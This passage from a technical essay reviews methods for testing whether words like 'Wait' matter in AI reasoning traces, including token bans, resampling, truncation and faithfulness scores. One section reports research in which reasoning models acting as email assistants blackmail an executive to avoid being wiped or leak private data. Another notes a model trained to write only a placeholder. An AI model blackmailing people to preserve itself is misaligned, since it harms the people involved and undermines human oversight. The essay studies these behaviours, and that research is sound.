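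Editing a reasoning trace can leave the model with a context it would not have written itself, which can bias the result in either direction. The model may do worse because the text is unfamiliar, which makes a useless word look necessary. It may also ignore the edit or repair it. If the experimenter deletes "7 times 12 is 84" from a trace and the model works out the product again two lines later, the step looks unnecessary even though the model needed it.

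A simple formula combines the two biases. Let $h$ be the accuracy, in percentage points, that the removed text is really worth, $r$ the share of that value the model recovers by writing the text again, and $c$ the points it loses to the strangeness alone. The experimenter observes a loss of

$$D=(1-r)\,h+c$$

A loss of 3 points could equally come from removing a useless word, if the removal itself disrupts the model's reasoning ($h=0$, $c=3$), or from removing a step that contributes 10 points, if the model restores that step 70% of the time ($h=10$, $r=0.7$, $c=0$).

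### How models react to edited text

Even sensible text can affect a model differently if another model wrote it. *From Simulation to Enaction* (G. and Lindsey, 2026) measured entropy, which is high when a model spreads its probability over many possible next tokens and low when it strongly favours a few. Five chat models answered the same 20 prompts, and each model then processed all five sets of answers. Every model had its lowest entropy on its own answers. Across the study, entropy was three to four times lower on a model's own text than on text it had not written.

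The effect was missing in models of about 2 billion parameters and in the base versions of Llama-3.1-70B and OLMo-3 32B. In OLMo-3, it appeared with fine-tuning, and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards strengthened it. G. and Lindsey traced part of it to an internal signal for how surprising the latest token was. Editing a trace may therefore make a model's next choices more random, whether or not the edit removed anything useful. The experiments used chat models answering ordinary prompts, so the effect could be larger or smaller in long mathematical traces.

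When a reasoning trace contains text the model would not have written, the model's reaction often begins with "Wait". In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) took 600 competition problems that all nine of their models had solved. They edited each model's own trace at five points and sampled eight continuations from every edit. Some edits were disruptive, such as random characters, a Wikipedia paragraph or a wrong step. The mildest was a single reasoning step written by another model.

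In unedited traces, about 15% of sentences expressed doubt. The share jumped after these edits and returned to normal within about five sentences. In one example, the step the experimenters put in was correct, but their edit still caused the model to write "Wait, actually, that's correct" before carrying on.

The models usually recovered, but they used more tokens to do so. QwQ-32B's traces grew by 8% after a step from another model and by 167% after the Wikipedia text. For the smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, the Wikipedia text added 665%.

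In a further test on logic problems, the measured benefit of adding "Wait" depended on how badly the experimenters had disrupted the trace. They appended the word directly after each edit and counted a problem as solved if at least five of the eight continuations were correct. Adding "Wait" raised the share of solved problems by 20.5 percentage points when the edit came a tenth of the way through the trace and switched it to an unrelated topic, but by only 0.6 points when the edit was a reasonable step from another model.

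One edit reduced doubt by having a chat model paraphrase the whole trace up to that point. The share of doubtful sentences fell to about 7%, both in the paraphrase and in what the reasoning model wrote next. This edit lowered accuracy more consistently than any other, and early paraphrasing shortened many traces by about 60%. Von Recum and colleagues conclude that the models lost a signal they use to correct themselves. That may be right, but the paraphrase changed the style of everything else too, so the drop in accuracy could also come from unfamiliar wording. A second paraphrase that kept the expressions of doubt and changed the rest would help separate the two explanations.

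A model can react to an edit without recognising it. Napa, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?*, warned four open reasoning models that someone might have altered their traces, then asked whether this had happened. The models often did no better than guessing, and otherwise only modestly better, even when half the trace was missing. In another test, the researchers told the models the type of edit and asked them to locate it. On one benchmark the models found an irrelevant inserted step 42.5% to 89.5% of the time, but a deleted or paraphrased step only a few per cent of the time.

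Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) found in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* that models often drifted back towards their usual answer without identifying the inserted text as foreign. Whether they flagged the text depended mainly on how unfamiliar its style was, while conflict with their usual preference mainly affected whether they abandoned it. Asking a model whether it noticed an edit is therefore a poor test of whether the edit affected its behaviour.

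### Measuring the disturbance

For a ban, there is an exact measure of how far the experimenter has pushed the model at each step. Let $p$ be the original distribution over next tokens, $m$ the total probability of the banned set $B$, and $\tilde p$ the distribution under the ban. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the average logarithm of the ratio between the new and old probabilities. Because that ratio is $1/(1-m)$ for every token that remains, the average is easy to find:

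$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\tilde p\,\|\,p)=\sum_{v\notin B}\tilde p(v)\log\frac{\tilde p(v)}{p(v)}=\sum_{v\notin B}\tilde p(v)\log\frac{1}{1-m}=-\log(1-m)$$

With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. The divergence is zero if the model would never have written a banned token, and grows without limit as $m$ approaches 1. (Taken in the opposite direction, from the original to the masked distribution, it is infinite, because the ban gives some possible tokens a probability of zero.)

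*The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs* (2026) uses the same measure for software that forces a model's output into a required format. It also extends the measure to a whole text. If $P$ and $Q$ are the distributions over complete traces without and with the ban, and $m_t$ is the banned probability at step $t$, then

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q\,\|\,P)=\mathbb{E}_Q\Big[\sum_t-\log(1-m_t)\Big]$$

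An experimenter can calculate this at almost no cost by recording $m_t$ while the ban is running.

*Oops, Wait* gives some values of $m$ from unrestricted traces. In DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, the average probability of "Wait" directly after a paragraph break, counting all spellings, was 15.4% in correct traces and 25.75% in incorrect ones. Banning the word there would therefore disturb incorrect traces about 1.8 times as much as correct ones (0.298 versus 0.167 nats). Banning "Wait", "Alternatively" and "But" together would remove 22.9% of the probability in correct traces and 42.0% in incorrect ones, or 0.260 and 0.544 nats.

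All these divergences are too low, because they start from average probabilities. The function $-\log(1-m)$ curves upwards, so a few large values of $m$ raise its average more than many small ones. Suppose that "Wait" has a probability of 88% at 17.5% of paragraph breaks and zero at the rest. Its average probability is still 15.4%, but the average divergence is 0.371 nats, more than twice the figure above. The experimenter has to take the logarithm at each position before averaging.

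Paragraph breaks are also where the word is most likely. In correct traces, its average probability was 2.15% after a full stop and 0.03% over all positions. The 0.03% figure is hard to reconcile with Kou and colleagues' count of 3.25 uses per thousand tokens (about 0.33%) in the same model on MATH-500. But both figures suggest that the disturbance is concentrated at a small share of positions.

Small disturbances accumulate over a trace. If a trace has 40 paragraph breaks with the same $m$ at each, 0.167 nats per break adds up to 6.7 nats, so a typical trace written under the ban would be about 800 times less likely without the ban than with it. At 0.298 nats per break, it would be about 150,000 times less likely.

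These numbers measure how much the ban changes what the model writes, which only roughly indicates how unusual the resulting text is for the model. If "Wait" has a probability of 50% at one position, banning it gives a divergence of 0.69 nats, but the model would have written something else half the time without the ban. A large divergence suggests that disturbance may explain a loss of accuracy, but does not show that it does.

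### A ban is different from a trace without the word

Banning a word can produce a different distribution of traces from resampling until the model leaves the word out by itself. *Attention Meets Reachability* (2026) proves this, and *The Parser Already Knows* (2026) gives a small example with strings of five binary digits. The rule allows 00000 and any string that starts with 1, which makes 17 strings. If the model gives all 32 possible strings the same probability, resampling until a string obeys the rule gives each permitted string a probability of 1/17. Masking one digit at a time instead gives 00000 a probability of 1/2, because both first digits are allowed, so half the strings start with 0, and the rule then allows only zeros.

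Banning the word "Wait" can force a model to continue after a mistake when it would nearly always have stopped to reconsider. Suppose half of a model's traces contain a mistake, and the model writes "Wait" after the mistake in 90% of them. It also writes "Wait" in 10% of the other traces. Among the traces that naturally lack the word, only 10% contain a mistake. Under a ban, every trace lacks the word, and 50% contain a mistake.

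Putting the model in contexts it would not have written itself partly helps when estimating the effect of a habit, because a fair comparison needs the same text before the point of intervention. Traces that naturally lack the marker would be a biased sample, since they would contain few mistakes. But the ban has its greatest effect where the model is least used to continuing without "Wait".

### Why failing traces contain more "Wait"

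A word can be more common in incorrect traces without causing wrong answers, as the earlier example with easy and hard questions showed. *Stop Unnecessary Reflection* found that the number of reflection tokens is related to problem complexity in the GPT-OSS and Qwen3-Thinking models. *Oops, Wait* compared correct with incorrect traces from 30 AIME questions, 100 graduate-level science questions and 100 MATH-500 questions without matching the traces by question, so difficulty may account for much of the difference. The paper describes these analyses as correlational.

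They also ran a suppression experiment in which, for each model, they banned either the five tokens most associated with incorrect traces or the five most associated with correct ones. In the distilled 32-billion-parameter model, banning the tokens associated with incorrect traces ("Wait", "Alternatively", "But", "In" and "If") lowered average accuracy over the three benchmarks from 81.0% to 77.3%. Banning those associated with correct traces ("I", "Therefore", "The", "Let" and "First") lowered it only to 80.2%. The researchers conclude that the tokens associated with incorrect traces matter more for reasoning.

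Another possible explanation is that banning the first group, which did more damage, also disrupted the model's predictions much more, as measured by KL. At paragraph breaks in failing traces, the first group holds 44.6% of the probability and the second 8.3%, which gives 0.590 and 0.086 nats. The first ban may not have been more disruptive overall, because the bans applied everywhere and words such as "The" and "I" are common in the middle of a paragraph. Banning all ten tokens gave 78.5%, slightly better than banning the first five alone. Neither explanation predicts that, and with only three runs per setting, some of these differences may be chance.

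### Sentences from the model's own distribution

On-policy resampling avoids unfamiliar text by replacing part of a trace with text the model itself generates from the same prefix. *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) compares this method with artificial edits. In its main scenario, a model acting as a company's email assistant reads that the company will wipe it at 5 p.m. and that the executive responsible is having an affair. Reasoning models sometimes respond with blackmail. In a second scenario, they may reveal the private information to others, which the researchers call whistleblowing.

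The researchers tried to deter this behaviour by inserting into the trace a sentence that expressed doubt, raised an ethical concern, considered the consequences, proposed an alternative, paused or questioned the approach. They wrote some of these sentences by hand and took others from another model's traces or from the same model in a different context. They generated the rest on-policy by sampling many possible next sentences from the model at that point in the trace and keeping those with the intended meaning.

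The artificial edits usually had little effect on the rate of blackmail or whistleblowing. The resampled sentences had much larger effects, and for some targets they eliminated the behaviour. The experimenters chose the five most influential positions in each trace, but random positions gave a similar pattern.

They also classified how the model responded in the text immediately around each insertion. The model could continue as if nothing had been inserted (no effect), acknowledge the sentence but keep its plan, or change its plan. An appendix repeats the analysis for mathematics problems. The table omits the cases where the model acknowledged the sentence but kept its plan, which make up the rest of each total.

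| Inserted sentence | Blackmail: no effect / new plan | Whistleblowing: no effect / new plan | Mathematics: no effect / new plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten | 24.5% / 64.7% | 14.0% / 78.5% | 9.2% / 64.7% |
| From another model | 26.1% / 64.2% | 25.7% / 70.5% | 24.2% / 49.9% |
| Same model, different context | 27.6% / 62.0% | 17.8% / 77.8% | 22.5% / 48.6% |
| Resampled | 11.4% / 67.4% | 7.1% / 87.4% | 32.3% / 55.1% |

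In the first two scenarios, the models ignored resampled sentences least often. In mathematics, they ignored resampled sentences most often and handwritten ones least often. Macar and colleagues suggest that mathematical corrections depend less on context, so a model can use one from an outside source. Alternatively, a natural sentence in a calculation may give the model nothing to react to, while a handwritten one may provoke a response because it is out of place. However, resampled sentences scored higher on a separate measure of the size of the local change, at 3.84 out of 5 compared with 3.49 to 3.59 for the others.

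The conclusion that artificial edits understate an effect may not apply to most experiments on "Wait", because they use mathematics. Even in the blackmail scenario, the handwritten and resampled sentences differ in content. The handwritten ones include general remarks such as "Actually, I'm not sure about this", while a resampled one such as "However, that's speculative" responds to the specific idea just before it. Some of the resampled sentences' greater effect may come from what they say about the plan, and would remain if an experimenter had written the same sentences.

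In another test, an automated agent with access to the model's token probabilities wrote sentences to insert. These sentences still had less effect than resampled ones. The researchers infer that fitting the model's distribution matters more than high token probability. If so, an inserted sentence may not work like a natural one even if it scores low on a measure like KL divergence.

An experiment that inserts a marker also needs a control that inserts something else. *Demystifying On-Policy Distillation* (2026) reports an experiment in which a stronger "teacher" model replaced a few tokens in a "student" model's trace. The student scored 28.4% alone, 32.9% when about 11 tokens per trace were replaced at random places, and 34.9% when the places were chosen for reflection words. Choosing places for reflection words made the student write many more reflection words of its own and lengthened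 its traces from 1,506 to 2,156 tokens, but its accuracy was not significantly higher than with random replacements ($p=0.29$). Without the random condition, the full 6.5-point gain would have seemed to come from the reflection words.

Large effects in opposite directions can also cancel out in an average. *When Does In-Context Search Help?* (2026) repeatedly let a model answer, then restarted its reasoning with "Wait". On some problems the success rate rose from 0 out of 20 attempts to nearly 100% within a few rounds, while in other cases it fell or stayed the same. The restarted model could do extra reasoning as well as check its answer, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of the word. The mixed results still suggest reporting each problem separately.

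### When a removed step comes back

Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, used resampling to measure how much each sentence of a trace influences the final answer. They ran the model 100 times from just after sentence $S_i$, and 100 times from just before it, so that it wrote a new sentence $T_i$ in that place. They then discarded the second kind of run whenever $T_i$ meant much the same as $S_i$. The counterfactual importance of the sentence is

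$$\mathrm{importance}(S_i)=D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[p(A'_{S_i}\mid T_i\not\approx S_i)\,\|\,p(A_{S_i})\big]$$

where $A_{S_i}$ is the final answer with the original sentence in place, $A'_{S_i}$ the answer after resampling, and $\not\approx$ means "differs in meaning from". The measure is zero if the answers have the same distribution either way. It is never negative, so it does not show whether a sentence helps or harms.

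The experiment used a 14-billion-parameter distilled model and ten math problems that it solved 25% to 75% of the time. Planning sentences and sentences that expressed uncertainty, including backtracking, had more influence than calculations or recalled facts. Sentences that only checked earlier work had less influence. An 8-billion-parameter model gave similar results.

In one problem, the model had to find how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. It first reasoned that five digits at four bits each make 20, overlooking that the leading 6 is 110 in binary and needs only three. As it pursued this idea, its chance of a correct answer fell steadily. Then it wrote a sentence proposing to convert the number to decimal, which sharply raised its chance of reaching the right answer, 19. Forcing an answer right after that sentence would have missed the effect, because the model had not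 yet done the conversion.

The formula has a blind spot, which Macar and colleagues tried to remove. A model that skips a re-check at one point may write it a few sentences later. They therefore defined a stricter version, counterfactual++ importance, which keeps only the runs where nothing similar to the removed sentence appears anywhere afterwards:

$$\mathrm{importance}^{++}(S_i)=D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[p(A'_{S_i}\mid \forall j\ge i:\ T_j\not\approx S_i)\,\|\,p(A_{S_i})\big]$$

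The difference can be large. Suppose the pencil model answers 75 in 90% of runs when it re-checks the product at once, and in 50% when it never does. (The remaining runs end at 65.) The stricter measure is

$$0.5\ln\frac{0.5}{0.9}+0.5\ln\frac{0.5}{0.1}\approx 0.51$$

But suppose that 80% of the runs that skip the re-check write it later and then do just as well as runs that didn't skip it. Overall, 82% of the runs that skip it end at 75. The ordinary measure is then only 0.03, so the re-check appears to have almost no effect even though it matters a great deal.

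The researchers defined a resilience score to measure how persistently a sentence returns. They resample from the sentence's position and search the new text for the closest match in meaning. If the match is close enough, they resample again from that match's position. The score is the number of rounds before the content stops returning.

In the blackmail scenario, statements about self-preservation usually disappeared after one to four rounds of removal, and their counterfactual++ importance was only about 0.001 to 0.003. Sentences that formed a plan scored higher on this measure, although the ordinary formula had shown little difference between sentence types. The corresponding test for reflection markers would be to remove the re-check each time it returned, however it was worded, until the model stopped writing it.

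The stricter measure introduces its own bias, because it selects runs by what happens after the intervention. A model that gets the product right on the next attempt does not need to re-check it, so the runs without a later re-check may be the easy ones. Those runs would then reach the correct answer without a re-check, and the measure would understate how much re-checking helps in the other runs.

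### Limits of resampling

Deciding whether two sentences mean the same thing requires a threshold. Bogdan and colleagues converted sentences into vectors and set the threshold at a cosine similarity of 0.8, the median between original and resampled sentences in their data. About half of all replacements therefore count as different, however much the sentences vary. *Thought Branches* also uses a median as its threshold but produces the vectors with a different model, so the same pair of sentences could count as similar in one study and different in the other.

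For reflection markers, this kind of filter may discard the comparison the experimenter wants. "Wait, 7 times 12 is 84" and "7 times 12 is 84" will probably count as similar, although only the first contains the marker. To study the marker itself, an experimenter could sort the resampled sentences by whether they contain it, and use similarity in meaning only to study the re-check.

There are also few natural comparisons when a model almost always writes the token being studied. If "Wait" has a probability of 88% at some position, only about 12 of 100 samples will lack it there. The standard error of an accuracy estimated from 12 samples can be as large as 14 percentage points. Bogdan and colleagues warn that their measure becomes unreliable with fewer than about ten usable alternatives.

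Whole traces without "wait" are rarer still. At the rate Kou and colleagues measured for the 32-billion-parameter distilled model, a 4,000-token trace contains 13 uses of the word on average. If the uses were independent, only about one trace in 440,000 would have none. In practice the uses cluster, so traces without it are more common than that, but they tend to come from runs that went unusually smoothly.

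Resampling also takes a lot of compute. The traces in *Thought Anchors* averaged 144 sentences and 4,208 tokens. Running the model 100 times from every sentence would generate roughly 30 million tokens for a single trace, if each continuation were about as long as the text it replaced.

Finally, resampling only covers what the model already tends to write. *MInTRL* (2026), which studied training with occasional outside corrections, found that the corrections led to promising prefixes that the model had difficulty reaching by sampling. They clearly raised reward early in training, but the advantage shrank as the model learned to produce similar text itself. A re-check that a model almost never writes could likewise be useful, but an experimenter would have to insert it to find out.

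## Cutting the reasoning short

Truncation is much cheaper than resampling, since the model only has to write an answer. A typical experiment goes like this:

1. The model answers each question normally, and the experimenter stores the trace and the answer.
2. The experimenter keeps the first part of the trace, such as the first half of its tokens, and deletes the rest.
3. The experimenter ends the reasoning there and adds a phrase such as "Therefore, the final answer is".
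4. The model completes the phrase, and the experimenter compares the new answer with the stored one or with the correct one.

Comparing with the stored answer in the last step shows whether the model had settled on that answer by the cut, even if it was wrong. Measuring what the deleted text did for accuracy requires comparing with the correct answer.

Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) introduced this test as "early answering" in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*. They wanted to know whether a model's written reasoning leads to its answer or merely justifies an answer it would have given anyway. If the answer stays the same after an early cut, the deleted text probably didn't produce it. In other tests, they added mistakes to the trace or replaced it with meaningless filler of the same length.

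### Averaging over every cut

A single cut gives a yes-or-no result for one position. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, combine cuts at every position into one score, the Causal Importance of Reasoning (CIR). Let $p_k$ be the probability that the model gives its original answer when it has to answer after the first $k$ tokens, and $p_T$ the same probability after all $T$ tokens. The score is

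$$\mathrm{CIR}=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{k=1}^{T}\mathrm{JS}\big(\mathrm{Bernoulli}(p_k)\,\|\,\mathrm{Bernoulli}(p_T)\big)$$

Bernoulli($p$) is a variable that is "yes" with probability $p$ and "no" otherwise. JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how far apart two distributions are. For probabilities $p$ and $q$ it equals

$$H\!\left(\frac{p+q}{2}\right)-\frac{H(p)+H(q)}{2}$$

where $H(p)=-p\log p-(1-p)\log(1-p)$ is the entropy. With logarithms to base 2, the divergence runs from 0 to 1.

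Take the pencil trace again, and treat each sentence as one token to keep the sum short. The probabilities are invented.

| Cut after | Probability of answering 75 | Divergence from the full trace |
|---|---|---|
| "7 times 12 is 74." | 0.1 | 0.531 |
| "Taking away 9 leaves 65." | 0.1 | 0.531 |
| "Wait, 7 times 12 is 84." | 0.9 | 0 |
| "Taking away 9 leaves 75." | 0.9 | 0 |

The average is 0.27. Suppose that in another run the model multiplies correctly at the start, gets 75, and then writes the same last two sentences as a check. If the probability of 75 is 0.9 after every sentence, CIR is zero. The same two sentences that corrected the answer in the first trace only confirm it here.

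With a late cut, the experimenter therefore can't distinguish padding from a check that would have mattered on another trace. If the model makes a mistake in 10% of traces and the check always catches it, the check adds 10 percentage points of accuracy. But an experimenter who tests traces one at a time will find that the check changes nothing in nine out of ten. To measure its value, the experimenter has to average over all the traces, including those with a mistake.

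The score also depends on how much the model writes after settling on an answer. Adding four more confirming sentences to the end of the original pencil trace would halve its CIR to 0.13, even though the correction would be just as necessary.

Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues used CIR to track a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, during reinforcement learning on 40 kinds of puzzle. CIR fell on 19 of them and ended below 0.1 on 18. Gains in accuracy did not correlate significantly with gains in CIR. In an extreme case, a Llama model trained on one kind of number puzzle came to write only "reasoning process here", the placeholder from its prompt. But on hard competition mathematics, CIR rose from 0.23 to 0.51 while accuracy rose from 11% to 56%, so the low scores on puzzles may be weak evidence about the problems used in most studies of "Wait".

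### Lost information

If the experimenter cuts the pencil trace just before "7 times 12 is 84", the model loses a number it needs as well as the step of working it out. It might do just as well if someone simply told it the number. Yu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *CRoS*, argue that truncation scores confuse these two losses. Their alternative keeps every line of the trace but shuffles the order:

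$$F=\ell(s)-\frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M}\ell(\tilde s^{(j)})$$

Here $\ell(s)$ is the average log-probability of the answer's tokens after the original trace $s$, and each $\tilde s^{(j)}$ is one of $M$ shuffled versions of $s$. A large $F$ means the answer depends on the order of the steps.

For part of their evidence, they used such scores as rewards. They trained a 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model on two kinds of puzzle, rewarding correct answers and, in some runs, adding a reward for one of the scores. The table gives results on five kinds of puzzle the model hadn't trained on. Another language model judged which steps were informative.

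| Additional reward | Average tokens | Informative steps | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,890 | 52% | 41.8% |
| Early answering | 350 | 41% | 34.2% |
| CIR | 316 | 31% | 34.2% |
| Shuffling | 1,762 | 54% | 46.8% |

The two rewards for sensitivity to truncation produced traces less than a fifth as long as those from ordinary training, and accuracy ended below the untrained model's 37.0%. Only 27% to 30% of these short traces explicitly derived the final answer, compared with 74% under the shuffling reward. Yu, Chen and colleagues suggest that the models learned to leave out useful information. If the answer is partly a guess, almost any cut to the trace can change it. Under the CIR formula, a model can also raise its score more simply, by stopping as soon as the answer is settled. Training could remove useful re-checks this way, since most of them only confirm an answer.

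The size of the effect is less certain. The truncation rewards had a weight of 1.0 and the shuffling reward only 0.3, so the truncation rewards may have distorted training more because they were larger. When the same team trained on only one of the two puzzles, training with the CIR reward gave 43.4% on the unseen puzzles, compared with 39.2% when only correct answers were rewarded. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues also used CIR as a reward and found no loss of accuracy, and in their models longer traces tended to have higher scores. Rewarding truncation sensitivity can therefore produce very short traces, but it does not always do so.

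Shuffling has its own confound, because the order of the steps can carry information too. The pencil trace contains both 65 and 75, and a reader knows which to believe because 75 comes later, after "Wait". If shuffling puts "Taking away 9 leaves 65" last, the model may well answer 65. The score would then rise partly because the order no longer shows which number is the correction.

### The phrase that demands an answer

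The added phrase is itself an intervention. *Your Models Have Thought Enough* (Han, Huang and colleagues, 2025) used a phrase like "Wait, I have enough information to get the final answer." It opens with "Wait", the marker that many truncation experiments are meant to study. Adding it also puts a claim in the context that the model has enough information, whether or not that is true.

Even a more neutral phrase makes the model commit to an answer at a point the experimenter sets. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (Scalena, Candussio and colleagues, 2026) added "Therefore, the final answer is" and the opening of the box that conventionally holds a mathematical answer. The paper calls this a "soft intervention" because the model might otherwise have continued to reason.

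Phrases also differ in how much room they leave for calculation. If the pencil trace stops after "7 times 12 is 84." and the model can write a whole sentence, it can subtract 9 in that sentence. The deleted subtraction will then look unnecessary, although the model has only moved it. Even an open answer box doesn't fully prevent this. Gemma 4, one of the models that Scalena and colleagues tested, wrote "21+56-7=70" as a final answer.

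A partial remedy is to add the same phrase after the complete trace and use that as the baseline. Scalena and colleagues did this, whereas Han and colleagues compared their shortened traces with complete ones that ended naturally. But the phrase fits better at the end of a finished argument than in the middle of a calculation, so this baseline will not remove all of its effect. An experimenter could try several phrases and report how much the result changes.

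### Some answers change without a cut

Han and colleagues ran a 7-billion-parameter distilled model on MATH-500 and kept the first 75%, 50% or 25% of each trace. Of the answers that were originally correct, over 90% stayed correct with 75% of the trace, about three quarters with 50%, and nearly half with 25%. They conclude that the model gathers the essential information early and that later steps contribute little.

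It isn't clear how many answers would have survived if the model had simply run again without any cut. Consider 100 invented questions of three kinds:

| Number of questions | Chance of a correct answer | Correct in run 1 | Correct in both runs | Wrong in run 1, correct in run 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | 100% | 70 | 70 | 0 |
| 20 | 50% | 10 | 5 | 5 |
| 10 | 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total: 100 | | 80 | 75 | 5 |

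Both runs use full traces, and each is expected to get 80 questions right. But the second run "preserves" only 75 of the 80 correct answers (93.75%) and "corrects" 5 of the 20 wrong ones (25%). These changes are retest error. They seem to go in one direction within each group because the answers were grouped by whether the first run got them right, so accuracy can only fall in the correct group and rise in the wrong one.

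For a question with chance $p$ of a correct answer, the expected share of correct answers that a full rerun preserves is

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[p^2]}{\mathbb{E}[p]}$$

where the averages run over all questions. In the example this is 0.75/0.80.

Suppose a cut preserves 92% of the correct answers and corrects 25% of the wrong ones. Accuracy falls from 80% to 0.92 × 80 + 0.25 × 20 = 78.6%, a drop of only 1.4 points, even though 8% of the correct answers were lost. Selecting only the originally correct answers can therefore make a cut look more harmful than it is, and selecting only the wrong ones can make it look more helpful.

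Han and colleagues tracked the wrong answers separately. More of them became correct as they cut more of the reasoning, which they took as evidence that long reasoning sometimes misleads the model. That is possible, but a shorter prefix also keeps less of the failed attempt, so the forced answer may be closer to a fresh try.

*When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence of how large retest error can be. Models answered each of 60 questions three times at temperature 0.6. On mathematics problems, Llama 3.1 8B gave the same answer all three times for only 75% of the questions. When three answers are not unanimous, at least two of the three possible pairs differ, so two runs would disagree on about 17% to 25% of the questions on average. On a planning task, a distilled 7-billion-parameter model gave the same answer all three times for 93%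 of the questions. The right baseline therefore depends on the model and the benchmark.

A full rerun is still not a perfect baseline, because a cut trace keeps the beginning of the original attempt. If that attempt was successful, its beginning may already contain the answer, so a cut trace could preserve more answers than a rerun even if cutting does some harm. The experimenter can add a second control by resampling from the same prefix. Comparing the resampled answers with the forced ones shows how much further reasoning helps from that point.

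### Locating the point where the answer settles

Instead of cutting at fixed percentages, Scalena and colleagues cut after every sentence. They used three reasoning models and four benchmarks covering mathematics, logic and science. After each cut they recorded the model's answer and its confidence $p_i$, the probability of the first token of that answer. The commitment boundary is the sentence with the largest rise in confidence:

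$$i^*=\arg\max_i\,(p_i-p_{i-1})$$

In gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, the largest rise in confidence was typically 4.6 times the second largest. The boundary often came after 13% to 23% of the tokens in Gemma 4's traces, and after 43% to 68% in gpt-oss-20b's. In every trace analysed, confidence after the boundary stayed above the midpoint between its level with no reasoning and its level with the full trace. The researchers call the text after the boundary epiphenomenal, meaning that it accompanies the answer without affecting it.

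These figures exclude traces where the model could answer correctly without reasoning, and those where reasoning raised its confidence in the correct answer by less than 0.5. They also exclude traces in which two different answers began with the same token, as 49 and 420 may both begin with "4", because the confidence measure can't distinguish such answers. These collisions affected about 9% of traces overall but 57% of Gemma 4's traces on AIME 2025.

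The confidence requirement may matter most for re-checking. It keeps only traces that end with at least 50% confidence in the correct answer, which excludes most of those in which the model abandoned a correct answer or failed to find its mistake. The boundary also tends to separate checks by outcome. A re-check that changes the answer may produce the largest rise in confidence and so become the boundary, while one that confirms the answer comes afterwards and counts as epiphenomenal. In the two pencil traces, the same sentence would fall on different sides of the boundary.

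Scalena and colleagues also altered numbers in gpt-oss-20b's AIME traces. When they changed 20% of the numbers after the boundary, 95% of the answers stayed the same, compared with 61% when they changed 20% of the numbers before it. But when they altered the earlier numbers, they also deleted everything after the boundary, including any re-check that could have caught the changes. And when they changed half the numbers after the boundary, 28% of the answers changed, which would be hard to explain if the model ignored that text.

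"Wait" and "but" were among the most common markers both before and after the boundary, so neither word shows whether the model is still deciding. The researchers then trained a detector to stop the model near the boundary. On MATH-500, one setting saved 39% of the tokens and kept 89% of the model's full-trace accuracy. A more cautious setting saved 26% and kept 98%. The detector sometimes stopped the model too early, which may explain part of the lost accuracy.

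### Choosing the best place to cut

Li and colleagues tested whether the text after commitment has any effect by comparing different cuts in the same trace. They used the logit lens, which converts a model's internal activations into probabilities for the next token, to estimate how strongly the model favoured the correct answer at each step. They focused on "confabulated" steps, where this estimate hardly changed and did not match whether the text had stated the answer yet.

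Li and colleagues tested eight models on each of seven benchmarks. They cut each of 2,088 traces separately at a confabulated step, a neighbouring step, and a random step. Comparing cuts within the same trace controls for differences in question difficulty. Accuracy was 7.8 points higher after the cut at the confabulated step than after the random cut, and 2.8 points higher than after the neighbouring one. They conclude that much of this text is unnecessary for the answer.

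The way they chose the step could produce much of this gain. Where a trace had several confabulated steps, they picked the one with the highest estimated probability of the correct answer. Suppose the real chance of answering correctly after four successive steps is 60%, 70%, 90% and 80%. A cut at the best point gives 90%, which is 15 points above the average for a random cut, even if the model needed every step before that point. Neither comparison includes the full trace, so the results also don't show whether the deleted text would have helped.

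The researchers also cut the reasoning at steps where the internal estimate jumped sharply. These steps seemed to reflect hidden work, so the researchers expected the cuts to lower accuracy. Instead, accuracy was 16.1 points higher than with random cuts. If cutting at supposed padding and cutting at supposed work both appear to help, the test doesn't distinguish padding from work well.

Compared with neighbouring cuts, cutting at confabulated steps gained about 8 points on two sets of logic puzzles but made no difference on MATH-500 or on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. This experiment therefore gives little reason to call the text padding on mathematics problems.

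Li and colleagues also ran a test that keeps the rest of the trace. In 1,733 traces, they replaced one confabulated step with text of the same length from another trace. Accuracy fell by 0.2 points, which is indistinguishable from zero, compared with 2.1 points when they replaced a random step. This is better evidence that confabulated steps matter less than others. But replacing a random step also reduced accuracy only slightly, so the models could usually manage without any single step, perhaps because nearby text repeats or implies its content.

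### A horizon near the end

In *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Ye, Wong and colleagues (2026) report a "reasoning horizon" at 70% to 85% of the chain, beyond which steps have little or even negative effect on the answer. They tested three instruction-tuned models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on bracket matching, logic and grade-school arithmetic, with 100 examples of each.

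They put an error into one step, such as "15 × 2 = 32", deleted all the later steps, and measured

$$\mathrm{NLDD}=\frac{LD_{\text{clean}}-LD_{\text{corrupt}}}{|LD_{\text{clean}}|}\times 100$$

$LD$ is the gap between the logits of the correct answer and the highest-scoring wrong answer, divided by a constant so that models can be compared. If the gap shrinks from 4 to 1, NLDD is 75. The horizon is the step at which an error does the most damage on average.

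The individual results vary more than the headline range. The horizon fell at step 5 or 6 of 8 in arithmetic, between steps 9 and 11 of 12 in bracket matching, and between steps 11 and 16 of 16 in logic. These positions range from 63% to 100% of the chain, and only three of the nine combinations of model and task fell between 70% and 85%. In two of the nine, the horizon was the last step, so there were no steps beyond it.

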